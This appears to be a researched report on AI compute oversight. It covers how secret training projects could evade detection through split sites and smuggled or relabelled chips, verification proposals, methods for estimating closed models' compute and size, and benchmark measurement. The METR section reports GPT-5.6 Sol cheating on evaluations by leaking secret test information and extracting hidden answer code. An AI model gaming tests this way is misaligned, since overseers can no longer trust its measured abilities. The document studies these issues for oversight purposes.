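Epoch's database of data centers covered 45 percent of the world's estimated AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent. The data centers in the database had 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. If those outside it get as much computing from each watt, they have about 18 gigawatts, with a range of 4 to 35.

Most of that capacity is probably unmapped rather than secret. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It says that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant capacity. Because a site can be missing from the database without being hidden, the 45 percent isn't the probability of finding a secret project, which could be higher or much lower.

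The percentage also depends on the count of chip sales. Smuggled Nvidia chips are counted in the world total under the wrong owner, but chips from an unknown factory would be missing from both the database and the total. Chip production has been hidden before. McGuire says that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of export controls. Blablová and Rahman put the number at over 2 million and describe how Huawei ordered through other companies. The dies had already left Taiwan when engineers took apart a Huawei chip and found that it matched dies TSMC had made for a Chinese firm called Sophgo.

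A government that wanted a secret project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 40,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which would cost $1.6 billion. In 100 days of training at 35 percent utilization, the chips would perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, sixty times the level at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The computers would draw 90 megawatts, or about 210 megawatts with Huawei's chips, at the ratio Epoch estimates for Horinger.

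A new 90-megawatt building with chillers and a substation would be visible in satellite images, although an analyst would have to look in the right place and recognize it. Its heat and electricity use would be less distinctive. The operator can't avoid releasing 90 megawatts of heat but could put the computers beside a smelter or power station that releases far more. A utility could notice the electrical load, but an outsider usually couldn't without access to the utility's records.

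National chip totals are too imprecise to reveal a project of this size. Epoch's count of Blackwells differed from Nvidia's figure by 460,000 chips, more than eleven times what the project needs. Records for a single customer can reveal much smaller discrepancies, as the Megaspeed inventory showed. A project the size of Colossus 2, with more than a million H100-equivalents, would be much harder to hide because it would need more than ten times as many chips as this project and close to a gigawatt of power.

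Splitting the project across sites makes each part less visible. With 20 sites, each would need 4.5 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary commercial data center. Training across sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly, but developers have found ways to reduce these exchanges. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a training method that matched normal training in their tests with 500 times less communication. They tested it on small models, so the results don't show that a frontier model could be trained as efficiently across 20 sites. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan warn that developers could use such methods to keep each site below a reporting threshold.

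More sites also mean more chances of exposure. If each site has an independent probability *e* of giving the project away, the probability that at least one of *n* sites does so is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

With 20 sites and a 5 percent risk of discovery at each, the probability that at least one is discovered is 64 percent. With a 1 percent risk, it is 18 percent. Satellites would contribute little to *e*, the risk at each site, because the buildings are so small. Most of the risk would come from suppliers, electricians and employees who talk, so it would be much lower in a country that punishes leaks severely.

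### Comparisons with arms control

Mauricio Baker made the most detailed comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He reviewed how governments had verified three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI development would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had managed. His conclusion applies to projects that use thousands of specialized chips. It also depends on two things governments don't have: a secure way to inspect chips without exposing commercial secrets, and an initial verification system they could expand quickly.

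His best argument is the supply chain. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and they need memory from a similarly small number of companies. Unlike plutonium, each finished chip can carry a serial number. A hidden stock of chips also matters less as others buy more and better ones. Huawei's orders from TSMC show that supply-chain controls can fail when nobody checks who the real customer is.

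Critics object that AI chips have ordinary uses. Governments can treat a secret reprocessing plant as suspicious in itself, but banks, hospitals and film studios have reasons to own AI chips that could also train a prohibited model. Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem with enrichment plants, which can make reactor fuel or weapons material, and they deal with it by measuring the plants' output. An AI data center's output is data, which an operator can encrypt or copy, so inspectors would have to monitor the computing itself.

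Better software also weakens any fixed limit on computing power. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14). At the eight-month rate, a developer two years from now would need only 12,500 H100-equivalents to do what takes 100,000 today. At the five-month rate, it would need about 3,600. By contrast, a threshold of eight kilograms of plutonium stays useful for decades, because bomb designers can't reduce the amount they need nearly as fast.

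Another objection is that computation leaves no physical trace of what was computed. Reprocessing releases krypton, enrichment leaves uranium particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, and reactor graphite preserves a record of past operation. By contrast, chips produce the same heat whatever they calculate, and they keep no record of past work unless designed to. This objection is strong for past activity but weaker for equipment, since engineers can take a chip apart and identify who made it, as they did with Huawei's.

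How much these objections matter depends on how small a violation inspectors must find. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that wants to halt the development of AI more capable than humans, proposed a treaty under which governments would monitor any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about 24 kilowatts, so no satellite could find them. Von Hippel and colleagues faced a similar choice in 1985, when they accepted that a superpower could secretly make a tonne of plutonium a year. A standard that ignored anything below 100,000 H100-equivalents would be easier to verify today, but software progress could soon make it too lax.

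### What needs access

Outside evidence alone could show whether a known gigawatt site is under construction and roughly how many chips the largest companies have bought. It could also show that a country's chip industry is far smaller than Nvidia's, since that conclusion would hold even if the estimates had large errors. It couldn't establish that a country has no secret project of 100,000 H100-equivalents, or that training at a known site stays within a limit.

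Several proposals would fill the first gap with reporting rules. ChinaTalk proposes requiring cloud companies to identify their customers to the US government, so that Chinese rentals could be counted rather than guessed at. A registry that tracked each chip from the factory to its owner would make it possible to count smuggled chips too, and inspectors could check the registry by visiting sites and reading serial numbers.

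Checking what the chips are used for would take more than counting them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run had produced the saved weights. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six partly independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of these devices.

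Inspections already happen on a small scale, with mixed results. Epoch AI quotes a report about a broker whose $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, yet Epoch lists the order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled to China. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told a House committee that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. This would have fooled an inspector who checked only the labels.

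Inspectors could instead verify a chip's identity electronically. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. Smugglers could keep their chips offline, but if the software were compulsory, inspectors would have a list of the chips that had stopped responding.

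## Estimating the size and training compute of closed AI models

A count of a company's chips gives an upper limit on the computing it could have used to train a model, but not the amount it actually used. Developers used to publish that amount, or enough detail to calculate it. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and the safety implications of large models.

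Other developers have become more secretive since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they publish. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers had rewritten the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave its model's training compute as 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. The 2025 index was still the latest in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

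AI companies have become less reliable even about publishing the documents that usually accompany a new model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5.

Legal reporting duties help regulators more than outside analysts. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to record their training compute and to notify the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP, but not to publish the number. California's law on frontier AI covers models above 10^26 FLOP and doesn't require developers to publish the number either. A developer that says one of these laws covers its model therefore reveals only a minimum for the model's training compute.

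### Two formulas for training compute

During training, a model processes each token in a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter: a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations. If *N* is the number of parameters that take part and *D* the number of training tokens, the training compute is

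$$C \approx 6\,N D$$

The other formula starts from the hardware. If *n* chips run for *t* seconds, *F* is the peak rate of each in FLOP/s and *u* is the utilization, then

$$C = n\,t\,F\,u$$

Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical utilization in large training runs. Epoch prefers the first formula when it has the inputs, because developers often don't report utilization and Epoch then has to assume a value.

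DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test because its developer published the inputs for both. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its parameters form many groups and only a few of the groups process any given token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. The formula needs the active number. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the compute was

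$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

This main stage, called pre-training, took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for China, with slower connections between chips but the same peak rate of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At full speed the chips would have performed

$$2.664 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

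Dividing the first result by the second gives a utilization of 35 percent, within Epoch's normal range.

The agreement is some evidence that DeepSeek reported its numbers honestly. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but the token and chip-hour counts are the company's own figures. A claim of fewer than about 0.9 million chip-hours would have implied utilization above 100 percent, which is impossible if all the arithmetic is 16-bit. DeepSeek did much of it with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast, so the actual minimum is about half that many hours. A smaller misstatement would be harder to catch. If the run had taken 4 million hours, utilization would have been 23 percent, which is poor but plausible.

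### When an input is missing

An analyst studying a closed model has to guess at least one of these inputs. The following table shows how some reasonable-looking guesses would have affected the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.

| Guess | Estimated FLOP | Compared with 3.3 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| All 671 billion parameters are active | 6.0 × 10^25 | 18 times too high |
| 20 training tokens per active parameter | 1.6 × 10^23 | 20 times too low |
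| Known chip-hours, 30% utilization | 2.8 × 10^24 | 13% too low |
| Known chip-hours, 50% utilization | 4.7 × 10^24 | 44% too high |
| Known chip-hours, 35% of the 8-bit peak | 6.6 × 10^24 | Twice too high |

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 Google DeepMind study of how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. DeepSeek used 400 tokens per active parameter. Erdil (2024) explains in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that a company that expects heavy use of a model has reason to make it smaller and train it for longer, because a small model is cheaper to run. An analyst who assumed that developers follow the Chinchilla ratio would therefore underestimate the amount of training data.

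The hardware formula looks much more reliable in the table only because the chip-hours are known. For a closed model, outsiders usually have to guess both the number of chips and the length of the training run.

Epoch AI labels its estimates by how much of this guessing they involve. It calls them confident, likely or speculative, with 90 percent ranges that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. It classes its GPT-4 figure as speculative because the figure rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. A speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP means the true value probably lies between 3 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^26, a range that includes both a modest model and one of the largest ever trained.

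### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's report also puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The total includes two short later stages of training, but the report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments.

When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, many commentators took the reported training cost of DeepSeek-V3 as the cost of the whole program. Others compared it with figures that may cover different costs. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, compares $5–6 million for DeepSeek-V3 with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o and calls DeepSeek cost-efficient, but doesn't explain what the $100 million includes.

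The $5.6 million doesn't include the price of the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train the model. At $28,200 each, the average H100 price Epoch AI estimated from Nvidia's accounts, the chips would have cost about $58 million, ten times the published figure. Experiments can also cost far more than the final run. Epoch's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving customers. DeepSeek hasn't published a similar breakdown. Its figure is useful for comparing final runs, but not for estimating how little a newcomer could spend to build such a model from scratch.

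### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

If a developer publishes no inputs, analysts can estimate a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known, and reads off the compute that would produce the closed model's score. To improve the estimate, Epoch combines many benchmarks, tests the fit by leaving some of them out, and considers how much computing power the developer had.

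A curve relating compute to performance can be used to estimate a closed model's training compute only if that model turned compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. So when Epoch estimated the compute of leading models from 2024, it compared them only with models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tests the link in the other direction, predicting scores from compute. It fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months and uses it to predict GPT-4.5's scores, assuming that OpenAI used ten times as much pre-training compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did about as well as the trend predicted, or better. Models from one company therefore gave a reasonable prediction for another company's model, at least when both used similar methods.

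Inferring training compute from scores would have failed for GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, which would have suggested that it used more compute. Epoch thinks it used less, because better techniques in the later stages of training let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. A curve fitted to older models could therefore overestimate a newer model's compute by a factor of about ten. Epoch also advises against using these estimates to study how compute affects performance, since that would be circular.

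### Inferring size from price and speed

Larger models cost more to run because the chips have to read the active parameters from memory and calculate with them to produce each new token. A model with more active parameters is therefore slower or needs more hardware. A company that sells access to a closed model publishes the price, and anyone can time the model's answers.

The price gives a rough idea of how many tokens each chip produces. If a chip costs *c* dollars an hour to use, the company charges *p* dollars per million tokens, and the price is *m* times the cost, each chip must produce

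$$r = \frac{10^{6}\,m\,c}{3{,}600\,p} \text{ tokens per second}$$

In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o. Erdil assumed an Nvidia H200 cost $3 an hour. If OpenAI sold at cost, each chip had to produce 83 tokens a second. If it charged four times its cost, each chip had to produce 333, which would require a much smaller model. The profit margin is secret, so outsiders can't tell from the price alone whether GPT-4o is a small model sold at a high margin or a larger one sold at a low margin.

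The speed at which a model generates text helps narrow estimates of its size. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second for each user, while GPT-4 Turbo produced at most 55 and cost three times as much. Erdil compared these figures with a model of how fast and cheaply an H200 system could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. He concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters, and said this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, so he guessed it had 400 billion parameters.

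The true error could be larger than a factor of two. Erdil started from a figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which OpenAI has never confirmed, and any error in that figure carries over to his estimate for GPT-4o. He also assumed that GPT-4o had the same proportions as GPT-4. Speed and price depend mostly on the active parameters, so a model that used a smaller share of its parameters for each token could be much larger than he estimated and still run as fast.

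Prices also change for reasons unrelated to size. The technical note *GPT 4.5* compares GPT-4.5's price of $150 per million output tokens with $15 for GPT-4o and takes the tenfold difference as a probable sign of GPT-4.5's size. Erdil gives a price of $10 for a later version of GPT-4o, which makes the difference fifteenfold. Both ratios suggest that GPT-4.5 was a much larger model, but they don't measure how much larger.

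### Inferring size from a model's answers

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that a commercial model's outputs could reveal part of its internal structure. They recovered the exact width (the number of values used to represent each token) of two older OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed the results. OpenAI and Google then restricted the outputs that had made this possible. Width is only one dimension of a model, so knowing it exactly doesn't give the number of parameters.

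Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate the total from how many obscure facts a model knows. A model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem, but it has to store an isolated fact such as a little-known researcher's field, and its storage capacity grows with its parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, largely with AI tools, and scored 89 open-weight models of known size. If *A* is a model's score, with deductions for wrong answers, the fitted line gives its size in billions of parameters as

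$$N = 10^{(A-0.132)/0.147}$$

GPT-5.5 scored 0.719, which implies about 9.7 trillion parameters. Li gave a 90 percent range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

The estimated size grows exponentially with the score, so small errors in the score have large effects. An error of one percentage point changes the estimate by 17 percent, and an error of ten points changes it almost fivefold. The largest open-weight model in the sample had 1.6 trillion parameters, so the GPT-5.5 figure also depends on the line continuing far beyond the data.

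In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, two researchers reran the original paper's analysis and found two serious problems. According to the original paper, a model's score on each level could fall below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, and so changed the slope of the line. Also, 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimates for the top closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion and increased the error factor from 3.0 to 5.7.

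They don't claim that 1.5 trillion is right. Li replied with results for several ways of scoring the answers and choosing the comparison models:

| Model | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.9 trillion | 10.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.7 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 trillion | 40.8 trillion |

Li conceded that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". He had chosen the version that best fitted the open-weight models, but a good fit to those models doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for closed ones. The two critics found another version that fitted the open-weight models slightly better but gave closed-model sizes that seemed too low even to the critics.

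The link between a model's size and its recall of obscure facts still held up in the tests. At a given size, models released in early 2026 recalled such facts no better than those from 2023, so this link has been more stable than the one between compute and benchmark scores. That may change, since developers could decide that obscure facts aren't worth training on. Recall also depends more closely on total parameters than on active ones, but the compute formula uses active parameters. An analyst who knew a model's total size exactly would still have to guess how much of it was active, and for DeepSeek-V3 the two numbers differ by a factor of 18.

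### Why newer training methods weaken the formulas

The formula *C* = 6*ND* works well when nearly all the compute goes into pre-training, as it usually did until about September 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most language models before then had used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, the stages that follow it. Developers then found ways to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers.

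The model has to write those attempts before it can learn from them. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2*N* operations, and training on it takes the usual 6*N*. If the model writes *G* tokens and trains on *T* of them, reinforcement learning adds roughly

$$C_{\text{RL}} \approx 2NG + 6NT$$

Suppose a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters generated 10 trillion tokens in attempts at problems and trained on half of them. This would take about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half the compute of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. An estimate based only on the size of the pre-training data would omit all of this compute. Developers rarely publish either token count. The usual utilization figures may not apply either, because the chips may spend much of their time waiting for a test program to check an answer.

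If a large model writes synthetic training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to write the data, or even to train the large model. Epoch raises this question without settling it. The same question applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Distillation also misleads anyone who infers compute from benchmark scores, because part of the smaller model's ability comes from computing that the developer did earlier.

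The formulas give the right answer for DeepSeek-V3's own final run, but they leave out some of the computing its abilities depended on. Its developers transferred reasoning skills to it from their R1 series of models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists only 5,000 chip-hours for post-training, about 0.2 percent of the total, and that figure doesn't include the computing used to train R1.

### Estimates for named models

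xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. Epoch AI estimates that training its successor, Grok 4, cost around $500 million. If that sum were all spent on renting H100s at $2 an hour, it would pay for 250 million H100-hours. At 30 to 50 percent utilization, the chips would perform roughly 2.7 to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, around a hundred times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V3. Doubling the assumed rent would halve this estimate.

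Epoch ranks GPT-5's training compute against that of other models but doesn't give a figure for it. Each earlier version of GPT used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch thinks that OpenAI instead put its effort into post-training a smaller model. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, and a model using the new techniques could match it with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 in the same way would have required more experiments and data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

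This account of a business decision is plausible, but Epoch didn't measure GPT-5's compute. Its cost figures are also rough. The illustration puts GPT-4.5 at about $200 million, while a footnote gives an expected cost only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. Errors of that size wouldn't change the ranking if the saving was close to tenfold. The ranking covers only the final training runs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

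No credible public estimate of training compute appears to exist for any closed frontier model released in 2026. The ten latest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, up to 18 November 2026, include capability scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 but no training compute for either. Epoch has instead been estimating a related quantity, the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

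A data center's capacity sets an upper limit on thegross compute used to train a model there. In 100 days at 35 percent utilization, a site with a million H100-equivalents, about the scale of Colossus 2, could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP at 16-bit precision, or 6 × 10^27 at 8-bit. But a developer may use only part of a site for training, or combine several sites. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, has said that the company had to train GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster because no single cluster was large enough.

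The alternatives to Li's estimates of the sizes of 2026 models are mostly guesses. In a forum discussion, *My picture of the present in AI*, one participant suggests that Anthropic's Claude Mythos might have 10 trillion parameters, reasoning from the memory of the Google chips that Anthropic may run it on. At one byte per parameter, such a model would need 10 terabytes. The full group of 9,216 chips mentioned in the discussion has about 1,770 terabytes, enough to hold a model more than 100 times larger, so memory hardly limits the size. The guess depends instead on how much larger than its previous model Anthropic would have wanted Mythos to be.

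## Measuring what a closed AI model can do

Outsiders have to test a closed model to find out whether it can break into a bank's network or prove a new theorem. They couldn't work this out even from an exact figure for its training compute. For most closed models, they can buy the same access as any customer, then send questions to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and read the answers.

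### From tasks to a score

A tester first chooses tasks that represent the ability being measured and that a program or an expert can score. The model only turns one text into another, so the tester also needs a harness, the software that presents the task, runs the model's commands, stores its notes and controls when the run ends. A model can respond to the same task differently each time, so the tester runs each task several times and averages the scores.

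If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of the score is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95 percent range is about two standard errors either way. A model that solves 60 percent of 43 problems has a range of about 45 to 75 percent. With 295 problems, the range narrows to between 54 and 66 percent. Running each problem ten times reduces the effect of luck on any one attempt, but there are still only 43 problems. The formula also ignores a poor harness, a wrong answer key and a leaked question, any of which can cause a larger error.

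Tests are better at establishing the least an AI model can do than the most. A model that passes a test without cheating or memorizing the answers can do those tasks under those conditions, but a model may fail because the tester used the wrong instructions or harness. Testers also can't calculate the most a model could do, because AI models have no known counterpart to the rocket equation.

### What scaling laws predict

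The nearest thing to a physical law in this field predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The Chinchilla researchers fitted this formula for a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

The predicted loss is 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens takes four times as much compute and lowers the loss to 1.89. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, which is *e* to the power *L*. Here perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.6, so the larger model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 6.6 equally likely tokens. OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #197*.

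A small, predictable fall in loss can accompany a large change in a particular ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes 13 percent of such tasks, and one that does so 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent. The formula doesn't give the success rate per step for any real task. It also leaves out post-training, which can add abilities without changing the pre-training loss.

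### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

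| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did on the Standard harness at the maximum reasoning setting. The 99.9 percent run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the 62.7 percent run. Both scores are valid. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, while the adapter's score is closer to what a customer using OpenAI's own tools would get.

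Comparing scores from the two harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same two features tripled Sol's scores. If they also tripled the 7.8 percent, Sol would have scored about 23 percent. Astra is much better than Sol on either harness, but the widely reported comparison exaggerated the difference.

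Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with its software, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. If this vendor's claim about its own product is right, a good harness can raise an older model to Astra's level on this test.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6 percent, while the published page gave 99.9. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed OpenAI's shifting figures to repeated testing under slightly different conditions in search of the highest score. The explanation here may be simpler, because the two numbers match the adapter results at the max and high settings. Choosing the best of six settings still inflates the score a little.

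ARC Prize now labels every score with the harness used. Scores on the Standard version still have room to improve, but on the adapter version a later model can beat Astra's best run by at most a tenth of a point.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on each task and then gives the same tasks to the model. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50 percent time horizon as the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* the model's horizon and *β* a number that sets how quickly success falls off, the fitted curve is

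$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The estimate depends heavily on results near that point, but few tasks are long enough to provide them for the best models.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

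| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

None of the three rules for scoring a cheating attempt is clearly right. Counting it as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for solving a task when it only found the answer key. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the resulting range extends past five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust, but it still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, partly from test scores that OpenAI supplied.

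The trend over time also depends on method. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time of the time horizon since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises the growth over a year from tenfold to seventeenfold. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier to achieve than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

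On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress continued on tasks that a program can check. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results clearly useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

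Critics had long suspected such a gap. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate performance on real research. His best evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of three hours or less, well below METR's lowest June estimate for Sol. But the success rate on the shorter tasks had doubled since March, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the measured rate down. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures or see which tasks it counted.

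### Correcting FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems written by experts for Epoch AI. Early on, other mathematicians gave a random sample a second review for Epoch AI and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced corrections affecting 42 percent. The reference site systems-analysis.ru counts 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, out of 350.

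The effect on scores is easy to estimate if a correct answer to a flawed problem always counts as wrong. With *a* for the share of problems that a model can solve and *e* for the share with fatal errors, its score is

$$s = a(1-e)$$

If a third of the problems are flawed, a perfect model scores 67 percent, and a model that can solve 60 percent scores 40 percent. Every model's score falls by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. When FrontierMath's errors were corrected, scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. But a chart that joined old scores to new ones would show a jump in ability when only the answer key had changed.

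The hardest level of the corrected version, Tier 4, was soon too easy for the best model. Astra scored 98 percent, missing about one of the 43 problems, so a better model could hardly score higher. OpenAI said in the launch announcement that the test had reached its ceiling.

### Combining tests into one index

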